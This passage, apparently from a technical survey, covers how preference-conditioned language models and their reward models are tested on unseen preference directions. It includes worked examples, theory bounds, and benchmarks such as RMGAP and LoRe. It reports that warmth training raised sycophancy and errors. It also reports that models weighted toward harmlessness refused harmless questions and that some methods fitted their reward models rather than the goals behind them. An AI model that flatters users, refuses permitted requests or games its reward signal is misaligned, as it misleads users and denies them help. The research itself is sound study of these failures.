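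- Miscalibration is the error along the requested change, divided by the size of that change. The model missed 0.2 of the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.5.
- Side effects are the unrequested change, divided by the total change that the model made. Here that is 0.3 / 0.36, or about 0.83.

The main test has 64 source texts with 32 goals each, and each goal changes three of the four qualities. The goals cover the possible combinations evenly, because real chat logs contain many requests for "more formal and longer" and few for "more formal but shorter". Llama-3.3 with 70 billion parameters had a median steering error of 0.452, and GPT-4.1 had 0.429. Miscalibration was 0.667 for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.455 for the one with 70 billion, but side effects stayed high, at 0.718 even for the best model. More detailed prompts reduced miscalibration but left most of the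 side effects. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not describe current models.

Requests that go against common patterns in text were harder. Llama-3.3's error was 0.404 when a request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions. A test that samples only typical requests would miss this difference.

Chang and colleagues also ran a transfer test. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning on requests to change either difficulty or formality, and then asked for changes to both. After training, average side effects rose from 0.216 to 0.322 for changes in the same direction and fell from 0.330 to 0.317 for changes in opposite directions. They conclude that the model generalizes to unseen instructions, because the difference between the two kinds of request fell from 0.114 to 0.005.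 But nearly all of that fall came from side effects getting worse on the easier, same-direction requests. Like a small preference gap, a small difference here can mean that the model handles every request equally badly.

Training can also have side effects on qualities that the test does not measure. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, to give warmer responses. They then asked factual and medical questions with known answers, had GPT-4o mark the responses, and checked its marks against human ones. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. Standard tests of knowledge and mathematics alone would have missed most of this damage,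 because the warm models did about as well on them as the originals. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

To test whether fine-tuning itself was the cause, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold-trained models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the original models' to 3 points higher. Asking for warmth in the system prompt instead of training for it had weaker and less consistent effects.

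Test results also depend on the model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave models more or less agreeable personas and measured how often they endorsed users' opinions. The correlation between agreeableness and endorsement varied substantially across models, and endorsement rates without a strong persona effect ranged from 0.12 to 1.00. A model that already agrees with users every time cannot become more sycophantic, so a test would find no side effect.

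*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that control gets steadily worse as requests become more specific, though it tests only one request at a time. *RealControlBench* (2026) compares prompting with methods that adjust a model's internal activations, using three models and five kinds of task. No method is consistently best, the target behaviour can improve while accuracy falls, and results are uneven on inputs unlike those used to develop the control method.

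*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) instead has models choose from a list of existing responses, each with human ratings for several attributes. The ratings determine exactly which response is best for any direction, so no reference model is needed. However, a model may pick the right response from a list without being able to write one like it.

### Assistants with adjustable traits

ChatGPT has had settings for warmth, enthusiasm and other traits since December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025). OpenAI's help page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, describes the lower warmth setting as keeping "the same response length and completeness" in a more neutral tone. An outside tester could check this claim by sending the same prompts at every setting, comparing response lengths and counting how many points from the default response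 remain. Accuracy also needs checking, given Ibrahim and colleagues' results. OpenAI also states that changing the personality "does not change what ChatGPT can or cannot do".

Published evidence on these settings is mostly informal. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* describes a reviewer's impressions, without measurements. More systematic work uses prompts that researchers write themselves. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), a University of Cambridge team measured the personality traits of 18 models with psychological tests. Gates Cambridge's account of the same study adds that the team could steer each trait to nine levels, and that the changes carried over to tasks such as writing social media posts. Larger models trained to follow instructions gave consistent results, but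 smaller ones did not. The study also avoided a flaw in earlier tests, which gave a model the whole questionnaire at once, so each answer influenced the next. A test of preference directions should likewise start a new conversation for every request.

The research chatbot in *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) has eight personality sliders with five positions each, which makes 390,625 combinations. Its designers defined the expected behaviour for every position of every slider and put the current values into the prompt with each message. These definitions do not specify how the traits interact, so a test would need to sample combinations, including unusual ones such as high vibrancy with low engagement.

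Tests should also cover the default setting, because a habit trained in one setting can spread to others. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's mentions of "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the rise to training for a "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, but further training spread the habit to other settings. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that GPT-5.5, which never offered the personality, mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause.

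## Finding the cause when control fails on unseen preferences

More training closes some transfer gaps but doesn't help with others, so a developer who has measured a gap needs to know its cause. It also helps to know how large a gap to expect. Geometry gives an upper limit on the gap for a model that reuses its response to the nearest trained direction for each new one.

### What reusing a trained direction can cost

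Let J₁ be the average scores, one per objective, that a model reaches at a trained direction v₁, and suppose that no model has a higher weighted score there. Let J* be the average scores of the best model at a new direction v. Serving v with the v₁ responses loses

v·J* − v·J₁ = (v − v₁)·(J* − J₁) + v₁·(J* − J₁)

≤ (v − v₁)·(J* − J₁) ≤ |v − v₁| × D,

where D is the largest distance between two achievable average reward vectors. The first inequality drops v₁·(J* − J₁), which cannot be positive because J₁ is the best at v₁. The second holds because a dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths.

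For unit vectors at an angle θ, the length of v − v₁ is 2 sin(θ/2). The largest possible losses are then:

| Angle to the nearest trained direction | Length of v − v₁ | D = 20 points | D = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.17 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| 30° | 0.52 | 10.4 | 2.6 |
| 45° | 0.77 | 15.3 | 3.8 |

In the summarizer example, the short summary is the best trained response at −45°, but at −60° it scores about 6.5 points lower than the one-line summary. The two summaries are 33.3 points apart and the two directions are 15° apart, so the loss for this pair can be at most 0.26 × 33.3 = 8.7 points.

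If the model already falls a few points short at v₁, those points add to the limit. D only has to cover average scores that are the best in some direction, so a developer can estimate it from models trained at the extremes. The estimate will be too low if there are better responses that none of those models writes.

In earlier work, He and colleagues saw no obvious drop on unseen mixtures, but all of those mixtures were within about 6° of a trained one. At 6° the limit is about a tenth of D, so a model that treated each unseen mixture as the nearest trained one might also have shown no obvious drop.

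Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a more general version for agents that act over many steps. They consider an environment that stays the same while the reward changes, as when an animal is sometimes thirsty and sometimes hungry. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the water and food obtained. A policy's successor features are the expected totals of each feature, with later amounts counting for less. Multiplying each total by its new weight and adding the results gives the policy's value under the new weights, with no further experience. For a language model, the features are the objective scores, the weights are the preference direction, and the successor features are the model's expected average score on each objective.

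Their method, generalized policy improvement, keeps several trained policies and always takes the action with the highest value under any of them. The result is at least as good as every stored policy. They also prove that its loss on a new task is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance to the nearest trained weights + ε),

where γ is the discount on later rewards, φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector and ε is the error in the estimated values. If a whole response counts as one action and the estimates are exact, this becomes 2 × φ_max × distance. Two vectors of length φ_max or less are never more than 2 × φ_max apart, so the limit based on D is at least as tight. It can be much tighter. With two scores from 0 to 100, φ_max can be 141, which gives a limit of 49 points at 10° instead of 3.5.

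In a navigation game whose rewards changed 250 times, an agent that reused old policies collected more than twice as much reward as an earlier method that also reused them. Training a simulated robot arm to reach four positions also made it better at reaching eight others.

These results all concern reusing trained behaviour, so they don't apply to a model that receives an unseen direction in its prompt. That prompt is a new input, and the model could respond to it in any way. A summarizer could be perfect at −45° and still write its longest summary at −60°. Lee and colleagues prove that a preference-conditioned model is within ε of the best possible worst case, but their proof assumes that the model is already within ε of the best achievable score at every direction, which is what is in doubt. Testing a grid of directions can show that ε is at least a certain size, but not that the model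 is close to the best score at every direction.

### Prompting with the nearest trained direction

Reusing a trained direction is also the most useful diagnostic test. The tester generates responses to the same requests with the target direction in the prompt and again with the nearest trained direction, then scores both sets against the target. If the trained direction scores higher, the model misinterpreted the target direction and could have produced better responses.

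Suppose three summarizers all write the short summary when prompted with −45°, but differ at −60°:

| Response to the −60° prompt | Its score at −60° | Score at −60° of the response to the −45° prompt | Best achievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | −10.0 | 6.5 | 13.1 |
| Short | 6.5 | 6.5 | 13.1 |
| One-line | 13.1 | 6.5 | 13.1 |

The summarizer that writes the medium summary falls 23.1 points short. Changing only the direction in the prompt recovers 16.6 of those points, so most of the gap comes from how it handles the number. No trained direction recovers the other 6.5. The summarizer that writes the short summary treats −60° like −45°. It may be unable to write one-line summaries, or it may never connect them with −60°. Asking it for "a one-line summary" in plain words can separate these explanations, because if it complies, it has the ability. The summarizer that writes the one-line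 summary has extrapolated correctly.

The comparison needs a control at a trained direction. If −15° is a trained direction and the model scores better on it when the prompt says −30° than when it says −15°, the model underreacts to weights everywhere, not just in unseen directions. The test also assumes that the scorer is accurate at the target.

The closest published experiment is the comparison by Tsoi and Dönmez described earlier, which used separate models for a few weights and reference models for the weights in between. When the nearest of six trained models replaced the reference model, the average difference was 1.06 points on the helpfulness scorer and 2.32 on the harmfulness scorer. With three trained models, it was 2.01 and 2.79. Each model served a single weight and had no weight in its prompt, so the differences come only from reusing models for other weights, not from errors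 in interpreting a weight in the prompt.

They also found that the model with the nearest weight often did not have the nearest scores, so a tester should try several trained directions, not only the closest. Picking the best direction on half of the requests and scoring it on the other half keeps a lucky result from looking like a real advantage.

### Too few training samples near the direction

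Training maximizes an average over the directions drawn, so gains elsewhere can outweigh a loss at a rare direction. Lee and colleagues prove this with a simple case. Suppose 10% of the draws fall in a region where good responses are hard to find. A change that gains 5 points on the other 90% and loses 5 points in that region raises the average by 4.5 − 0.5 = 4 points, so training favours it. The same change would raise the average whenever the region gets less than half of the draws.

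The number of samples needed depends on the objectives. Lee and colleagues trained models on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which people compared responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, using three fixed ways of drawing mixtures. Drawing mostly balanced mixtures worked best of the three for trading off harmlessness against helpfulness, but worst for humour against helpfulness, where the model's trade-offs fell within a narrow range. Drawing mostly extreme mixtures widened the range, but none of the three methods fully covered the hard regions.

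If training sampled preference directions too sparsely in some regions, the model performs worse as samples become sparser but follows directions well elsewhere. In a sparse region, it often responds as it would to a neighbouring direction, so the two prompts in the diagnostic test score about the same. To confirm the cause, the developer can briefly continue training two copies of the model for the same number of steps, one with extra samples near the weak direction and one with the original samples. If only the copy with extra samples improves there, sampling was too sparse.

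If neither copy improves, the training responses may be the problem. Directional Preference Alignment keeps the best of 16 responses for each direction. If none of the 16 is a one-line summary, extra draws at −60° only teach the model to write short summaries again. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, found a similar shortage in HH-RLHF, where most responses had middling scores on both objectives and few were near the Pareto front. They had their model generate 20,000 new responses aimed at the front and discarded those below the 70th percentile on every objective. Fine-tuning on the rest improved the trade-offs. Generating new responses also has theoretical support. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that preference learning converges much faster when each round uses responses from the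 updated model than when all responses come from the starting model.

### Weights that the model treats as labels

A preference direction appears in the prompt as text. A model trained on four directions may have learned a separate style for each string of digits without learning that the numbers lie on a scale. It would then have no style for a fifth string, so it might respond in its default style or in the style of whichever trained string looks most similar.

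A model can also learn to ignore the weights in its prompt. MO-ODPO, the online multi-objective version of DPO, samples two responses, marks the one with the higher weighted score as preferred, and trains on the pair. The direction of the weights affects training only when it changes which response wins. In the summarizer example, the long summary beats the short one at 0° and loses to it at −30°, so training on this pair teaches the model to use the direction. The short summary beats the padded one at every angle from 0° to −90°, so training on that pair favors the short summary at all of those angles. If most pairs are like the second one, training does little to make the model use the weights.

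Lee and colleagues saw this kind of collapse when they reimplemented MO-ODPO on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. The model's average scores were almost the same for every mixture, and further passes through the data improved them slightly without spreading them out. MO-ODPO's developers had trained a larger model for longer, and its scores did vary across mixtures. Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to their own setting and conclude that the result depends mainly on how well the starting model already responds to such prompts.

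The penalty for drifting from the starting model can have a similar effect. With two objectives, a model that ignores the direction gets, on average, half of each reward, so the same penalty holds it back twice as strongly as it would a model trained on one objective. Lee and colleagues show that dividing the penalty by the number of objectives corrects for this, and the change improved their own model's trade-offs. The correction is exact only for a model that ignores the direction completely.

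Other evidence suggests that a model can learn to use stated weights in general. Lee and colleagues took a model trained to trade off harmlessness against helpfulness and changed only the text in front of the prompt to ask for humour against helpfulness. They also did the reverse. The trained model covered most of the new range of trade-offs, a range four to five times wider than the same prompts produced in the untrained model. Helpfulness was in both pairs, though, so only one of the two objectives was new each time.

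To check whether a model treats preference weights as labels instead of quantities, a tester can change the angle of the preference direction in small steps and plot the scores and length of the responses. If the model treats weights as quantities, these should change in a consistent order, though not always smoothly. If it treats them as labels, they may stay flat, jump between their values at trained directions or go the wrong way. The tester can also write the same direction in several forms, such as "80% helpful, 20% brief", "four parts helpful to one part brief" and the same weights in reverse order. The scores should be nearly equal. Since any unfamiliar format can confuse a model, the tester should also measure how much the format affects scores at a trained direction.

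The wording around the weights also affects control. When Lee and colleagues removed the descriptions of the objectives from the prompt, their model covered less of the range at the extremes, especially for humour against helpfulness. They also suspect that a long request weakens the effect of the preference line at the start of the prompt, so comparing short and long requests is worthwhile.

### Requests for scores that no response can have

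Reward-conditioned fine-tuning avoids reinforcement learning by putting target scores in the prompt. In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to rate responses from 0 to 9 on seven attributes, including quality, helpfulness, humour and toxicity. They used it to label several hundred thousand conversations, then fine-tuned a language model to produce each response from the prompt and that response's labels. Finally, they sampled new responses with quality set to 9, labelled them with the rating model and fine-tuned on the results. Users of the finished model write the labels they want in the prompt.

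For that last step, they requested only combinations of labels that occurred in their data. Users can request any combination, and seven attributes with ten values each allow ten million. The main evaluation used only one, with quality and helpfulness at 9 and everything else at 0. GPT-4 gave that version a total score 4% above ChatGPT-3.5's, but this doesn't show how the model performs on other combinations.

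*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original SteerLM method doesn't explicitly make responses match the requested labels. SteerLM 2.0 samples several responses and adds a training loss that favours those that fit the request. This should help when a fitting response exists, but training can't produce one when none does, as with a very helpful but very short summary of *Romeo and Juliet*.

Rewards-in-Context, the method of Yang and colleagues, also trains on target scores but lets users state weights, which it converts into targets. Each objective's scores are rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the available targets run from about −4 to +4. With two objectives, a weight of at least 0.5 becomes the maximum target, and smaller weights scale down from there. Yang and colleagues also tested a plain linear conversion:

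| Weights | Targets in Rewards-in-Context | Targets under the linear conversion |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | +4, +4 | 0, 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | +4, +2.4 | +0.8, −0.8 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | +4, −0.8 | +2.4, −2.4 |
| (1, 0) | +4, −4 | +4, −4 |

A balanced user therefore asks for a response four standard deviations above average on both objectives. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, about one response in a billion in the data would score that high on both. Such responses are even rarer when the objectives conflict. In the last row, the user gives harmlessness no weight and so is indifferent to it, but the conversion asks for the least harmless response in the range.

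It is less clear whether unreachable targets do harm in practice. Wang and colleagues didn't test their objection to such targets. When they compared their model with SteerLM, they gave SteerLM the highest helpfulness score in the data for each verbosity score, so every target had occurred at least once. Yang and colleagues found that the conversion with the unreachable +4, +4 gave better trade-offs than the linear one. The scores their model obtained rose with the scores they requested, so requesting unreachable scores still moved it in a useful direction. That supports using high targets to get good responses, but it doesn't mean that a user will get the scores in the prompt.

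When target scores are unreachable for some prompts, the model hits them on easy questions and misses them on demanding ones. To test for this, a developer can sample many responses to a failing prompt, preferably from several models, choose one on the Pareto front, and use its scores as the new targets. If the model hits the new targets, the original ones were the problem. If it still misses, it handles target scores badly even when they are reachable.

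### Objectives with little to trade off

A model that gives nearly the same response for every direction may be correct. If one response is best on both objectives, every user should get it, and the model loses nothing on unseen directions. In this case, D in the limit above is small. With D = 5 points, reusing the response for a direction 45° away loses at most 3.8 points.

Tsoi and Dönmez tried to predict such cases before training with two measurements. The conflict rate is the share of response pairs in the training data for which the two objectives favour different responses. The score correlation shows whether the starting model's more helpful responses also score higher on the second objective. Each row below pairs one objective with helpfulness:

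| Second objective | Dataset | Score correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both objectives improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | HelpSteer | 0.98 | 3% | All |
| Complexity | HelpSteer | 0.10 | 20% | 2 of 5 |
| Brevity | HelpSteer | 0.16 | 77% | None |
| Truthfulness | UltraFeedback | 0.81 | 19% | None |

The measurements were a good guide for the HelpSteer objectives, which people rated. One model can serve users who want correctness and users who want helpfulness, and Tsoi and Dönmez argue that offering them a control would be "a false choice". Brevity involves a real trade-off. The measurements failed on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated, at least partly because of the long, repetitive responses described earlier. On such data, a developer should control for length and repetition before relying on either measurement.

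Unrelated objectives can also leave little to trade off, because a response can be good on both. Lee and colleagues found that their scorers for summary quality and faithfulness ranked pairs of summaries in the same order 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Their scorers for harmlessness and helpfulness agreed only 26% of the time. With a different scorer for summary quality, which also agreed with the faithfulness scorer 44% of the time, their model gave nearly identical responses for every mixture. Even separate models trained for each mixture differed only slightly.

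A preference-conditioned model's scores may barely change with the weights because there was little to learn or because the model ignores the weights. A developer can distinguish these causes by training one model on each objective alone and comparing their average scores. If the scores are close together, there was little to learn. If they are far apart and the preference-conditioned model's scores still barely change, it is failing to respond to the weights.

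### Trade-offs that no weights select

No preference direction selects the medium-length summary, because it lies in a concave part of the Pareto front. Mixing long and short summaries makes up for this on average, but a user who wants a medium-length summary and asks once still gets a long or a short one.

A model's responses can jump from one kind to another between neighbouring directions without a transfer gap, because its weighted score can still be the best achievable in every direction, trained or unseen. The jumps are easiest to see on single prompts, since the best response changes at different angles for each prompt and averaging over many prompts smooths the jumps out. If the score also falls far short of the best achievable, that suggests the model treats weights as labels.

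To confirm a dent, the tester scores the wanted response and its alternatives at many angles. If the wanted response never ranks first, changing the weight or adding training samples will not select it, and the request needs another form. One option is to set a limit, such as "the most helpful summary with a verbosity score below 55", which selects the medium summary. Another is to use a model that takes target scores, such as helpfulness 70 and verbosity 52. That model can produce responses in the dent, but users can also ask it for scores that no response can meet.

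## Checking whether the reward model can score unseen preferences

All of the tests so far assume that the reward model scores responses correctly. In many experiments, the same reward model supplies the training signal, picks the responses to train on and grades the finished model. Wang and colleagues used theirs for all three purposes in Directional Preference Alignment. Training then passes the reward model's mistakes on to the language model, and the evaluation counts them as successes.

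### How a scorer can hide a gap or create one

In the summarizer example, the one-line summary is the best response at −60°, where it scores 13.1 and the short summary scores 6.5. Suppose the scorer was trained on few one-line summaries and gives this one 20 for helpfulness instead of 40. The one-line summary's weighted score drops to 3.1, so the short summary ranks first. A summarizer that writes short summaries at −60° then appears to have no transfer gap.

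The opposite error creates a gap. If the scorer gives the three words "Two lovers die" 45 for helpfulness and 4 for verbosity, their weighted score is 19.0. A summarizer that correctly writes the one-line summary then scores 6 points lower than this unwanted response.

The same scoring errors can be harmless in one direction and serious in another. Suppose the scorer rates a response 2 points too high for helpfulness and 10 points too high for verbosity. The weighted score is then 2 points too high at 0° but almost 8 points too low at −60°. Checking the scorer only near 0° would miss most of the verbosity error, so a developer should check each objective separately or check the weighted score in every direction the test uses.

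Directional Preference Alignment keeps the highest-scoring of 16 responses, which favors responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose that true quality and scoring error vary independently among the 16, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. The winner would then score about 12.5 points above the average response, but only half of that lead would be real quality. Random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of prompts, but systematic ones, such as extra points for a certain opening phrase, do not, and fine-tuning teaches them to the language model. Wang and colleagues warn that their method may amplify any bias in the reward model, and that a reward model that misses harmful content could lead the language model to produce it.

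### Scoring the same responses again

The remedy is to score the stored responses with reward models that were not used in training. Because the responses stay the same, any change in the results comes from the scorer.

The developer chooses one new reward model per objective, preferably with different training data and a different base model from the old one, and scores every stored response with it. The developer then standardizes the old and new scores on the same set of responses, because a difference in scale would silently change the preference direction being tested. The best of 128 samples under the old reward model may not be the best under the new one, so the developer should pick the reference again from the stored samples before recalculating the shortfalls.

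A gap that appears under both scorers probably comes from the language model. If it appears under only one, people should read the responses on which the scorers disagree most.

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues re-scored their models' existing responses on two datasets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, with one new reward model for harmlessness and another for helpfulness. They had trained all the models against two small reward models fitted to HH-RLHF. Their own method, MAESTRO, still had the best Pareto front on both datasets. Rewards-in-Context, which puts target scores in the prompt, dropped sharply, and its front fell well inside those of the methods trained with reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues conclude that it had fitted the original reward models rather than the objectives behind them.

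That explanation is plausible, since Rewards-in-Context learns to reproduce the scores of specific models. But it was already behind on BeaverTails under the original scorers, where its hypervolume was 6.6, the lowest of the five methods, and MAESTRO's was 10.6. MAESTRO had also trained on mixtures from the whole range, so its result is evidence of transfer to another scorer but does not test off-distribution directions.

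Re-scoring also exposed a fault in every method. When the prompt put most of the weight on harmlessness, models trained on HH-RLHF refused harmless questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The original harmlessness scorer rewarded these refusals and the new one penalized them, so half of every front got worse on both objectives. Comparing the methods under the original scorer could not have revealed this, because that scorer rewarded the same mistake in all of them. The problem did not arise on BeaverTails, where the prompts are harmful and a refusal is usually right, and Lee and colleagues treat that dataset as the clean comparison.

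In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared their Directional Preference Alignment model with Zephyr-7B-Beta, a DPO model trained from the same starting point on the same data. On 2,000 validation prompts scored by their own reward model, their model beat DPO on helpfulness and verbosity together after every round of training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-turbo compares responses to 805 prompts with its own, their model beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. They suggest that their reward model and GPT-4-turbo have different preferences, and that fitting one closely does not guarantee good results with the other.

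Changing the scorer also changed what was scored, because GPT-4-turbo gave one overall verdict while the reward model scored two objectives. A judge biased towards longer responses would also favour DPO, although AlpacaEval 2.0 adjusts for length. The benchmark therefore shows that the lead over DPO depended partly on the scorer, but not how much. Scoring the original validation responses with a second helpfulness model and counting their words would have tested this more directly.

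### Two scorers for one objective

Two good helpfulness scorers will not agree completely. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how well reward models carry over between datasets meant to capture the same quality. They used Anthropic's conversations from HH-RLHF, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback for helpfulness, and three other datasets for harmlessness. They trained a reward model on one dataset and tested it on the others without adjustment. Accuracy is the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the dataset.

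Le and colleagues studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model (here 1 to 1.7 billion parameters) labels the data for a larger one (8 billion). On new pairs from the training dataset, the larger models were on average only 1.0 point less accurate than models trained on the dataset's own labels. On other datasets they were 6.4 points behind. Le and colleagues attribute 1.15 of those points to the weak labels. Subtracting the weak labels' share leaves 5.2 points for each of the four training methods they compared, so most of the loss comes from changing datasets and would remain with perfect labels.

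Their remedy, ANCHOR, adds a penalty during training whenever the model's internal activations on a response move away from those of a frozen copy of the original model, to preserve general knowledge that one dataset would otherwise overwrite. It reduced the average loss on other datasets to 5.45 points and added about 14% to training time in the run they measured. In one setting, a Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 beat its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data by 1.5 points with ordinary training, 3.8 with early stopping and 8.2 with ANCHOR. Some pairs of datasets stayed difficult. A Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR was still 2.6 points worse than its teacher on Anthropic's data.

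The datasets differ in prompts, response styles and annotators at once, so the experiments can't show which difference matters most. The results mean that some disagreement between two helpfulness scorers is normal in re-scoring, even when neither is faulty.

Two scorers can even disagree after learning from the same people. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that a single Bradley-Terry model can't represent a mixture of user types. What it learns from pooled choices also depends on which responses the annotators happened to compare, however much data there is. In one of their examples, equal numbers of three types rate a short, a medium and a long summary:

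| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, but it wins about 50.3% of pooled comparisons against each of the others because a choice records only which summary won, not by how much. A single reward model fitted to these choices ranks it first.

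### RMGAP: the same task with different wishes

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested directly whether reward models adjust their rankings to what a user wants. They describe the style of a response along five dimensions. Each has five levels, with three steps between the two extremes:

| Dimension | First level | Last level |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | casual | highly formal |
| Conciseness | terse | verbose |
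| Technicality | layman | highly specialized |
| Objectivity | highly subjective | strictly objective |
| Structural coherence | fragmented | rigorous |

The prompts came from public datasets for chat, writing, reasoning and safety, excluding any that already assigned the model a role. Each prompt was paired with four style profiles, any two of which differ by at least 8 levels in total across the five dimensions. Seven frontier models wrote the responses, one per profile.

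The original prompts didn't favour any of the four styles, so a model read all four responses together and wrote a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which only that response would be suitable. For example, when the task is to define armed robbery, the terse, highly formal response is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and the casual, wordy one with a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, making 12 prompts per instance. Two models reviewed the results, and GPT-5.1 settled their disagreements. Zhou and Li also checked the mathematics and code for correctness and inspected a random 20% of instances by hand. The finished benchmark has 1,097 instances, 4,388 responses and 13,164 prompts.

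The 24 configurations tested are of three kinds. Scalar reward models output a score directly. Generative reward models are language models that rate or rank responses. Implicit reward models are DPO-trained models, whose probabilities imply a reward. Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the matching response ranks above one of the other three. Best-of-four accuracy is the share of cases in which it ranks above all three. Consistency is the share of cases in which all three phrasings of a prompt produce exactly the same ranking. The table gives averages over the four domains, in percent. The last two rows are calculated baselines.

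| Scorer | Pairwise | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four at once | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, score from token probabilities | 66.8 | 43.8 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, rating each separately | 58.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, rating each separately | 52.5 | 29.2 | 42.3 |
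| Random guessing | 50 | 25 | 0.2 |
| A scorer that ignores the prompt | 50 | 25 | 100 |

Even the best scorers picked the wrong response about half the time. Size helped little, as the 8-billion-parameter scalar model matched a model with 235 billion parameters, which was also far less stable when the wording changed. Reasoning was the hardest domain for the scalar models. Zhou and Li suggest this is because derivations and code leave less room for differences in style. Writing was the hardest for the generative models, perhaps because its responses are the longest.

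Consistency is useful only together with accuracy. As the last row shows, a scorer that always prefers the same response, whatever the request, is perfectly consistent but right exactly as often as chance. The two DPO-trained models came close to this, with best-of-four accuracy of 30% to 31% and consistency of 56% to 59%.

RMGAP puts the preference in the prompt, whereas a weighted score expresses it only through the weights, so the scorer never receives it. The benchmark is still relevant to weighted scores because users also describe their situation in the request. If a helpfulness scorer gives the legal definition the same high score when the request is for the teenagers' workshop, no weighting of helpfulness and verbosity will reliably correct the error.

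Zhou and Li acknowledge several limits. Models wrote all of the prompts and responses, so the ranking of reward models might differ on text from real users. The five dimensions leave out culture and personal background, and all of the text is in English. They did not train any language model with the reward models they tested, and they cite earlier work in which reward models with better benchmark scores did not produce better trained models. A developer can use RMGAP to rule out a reward model that barely responds to requests, but a high score does not guarantee that training with that reward model will work well.

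### Reward models for users who were absent from training

General-purpose scorers also have trouble with individual tastes. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, did not exceed 76% accuracy in any domain. Larger models were not reliably better. A 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model did worse than the 7-billion version in every domain, by nearly 8 points in one. Scorers given no information about the user still beat chance, which the paper attributes to a partial overlap between personal tastes and what most people like.

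*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes each user by weights over a few reward functions, so it can fit a scorer to a new person without training another reward model. These functions resemble objectives, but they are learned from people's choices and nobody has to name them. The weights are never negative and sum to one, like the preference directions in Lee and colleagues' notation.

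Training fits the shared functions and every training user's weights together, so that the resulting scores predict the choices under the Bradley-Terry model. For a new user, the functions R stay fixed and only the weights w change:

w_new = the w that minimizes Σ log(1 + exp(−w · (R(chosen) − R(rejected))))

A few of the user's choices are enough to estimate the weights because there are few weights to find. Suppose one reward function scores detail and another scores brevity, with weights w and 1 − w. A new user compares four pairs of summaries, and in each pair the longer summary leads by 2 points on detail and trails by 2 on brevity. The shorter summary therefore leads by 2(1 − 2w) points overall. If the user picks the shorter one three times out of four, the 75% rate corresponds to a lead of 1.1, which gives w = 0.23. If the user had picked it only twice, w would be 0.5, so four choices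 give a usable but rough estimate.

Bose and colleagues compared this method with a single reward model for everyone, using new response pairs from users who were absent from training:

| Users | Choices per new user | Single model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic users with very diverse tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| 20 annotators of Reddit summaries | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| 643 participants in PRISM, a survey of chatbot users from 75 countries | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

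On PRISM, LoRe was as accurate for new users as for training users. The accuracy of PAL, an earlier personalization method, fell from 70.8% for training users to 59.0% for new users, so testing only on training users would have made the two methods look equally accurate.

These tests are easier than they appear. Both the old and new synthetic users are mixtures of the same ten existing reward models, and each of their pairs compares a user's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. The real users were split at random, so the new ones come from the same population as the others. The results therefore support transfer to new weightings of tastes found among the training users, but they are not evidence about tastes those users lacked.

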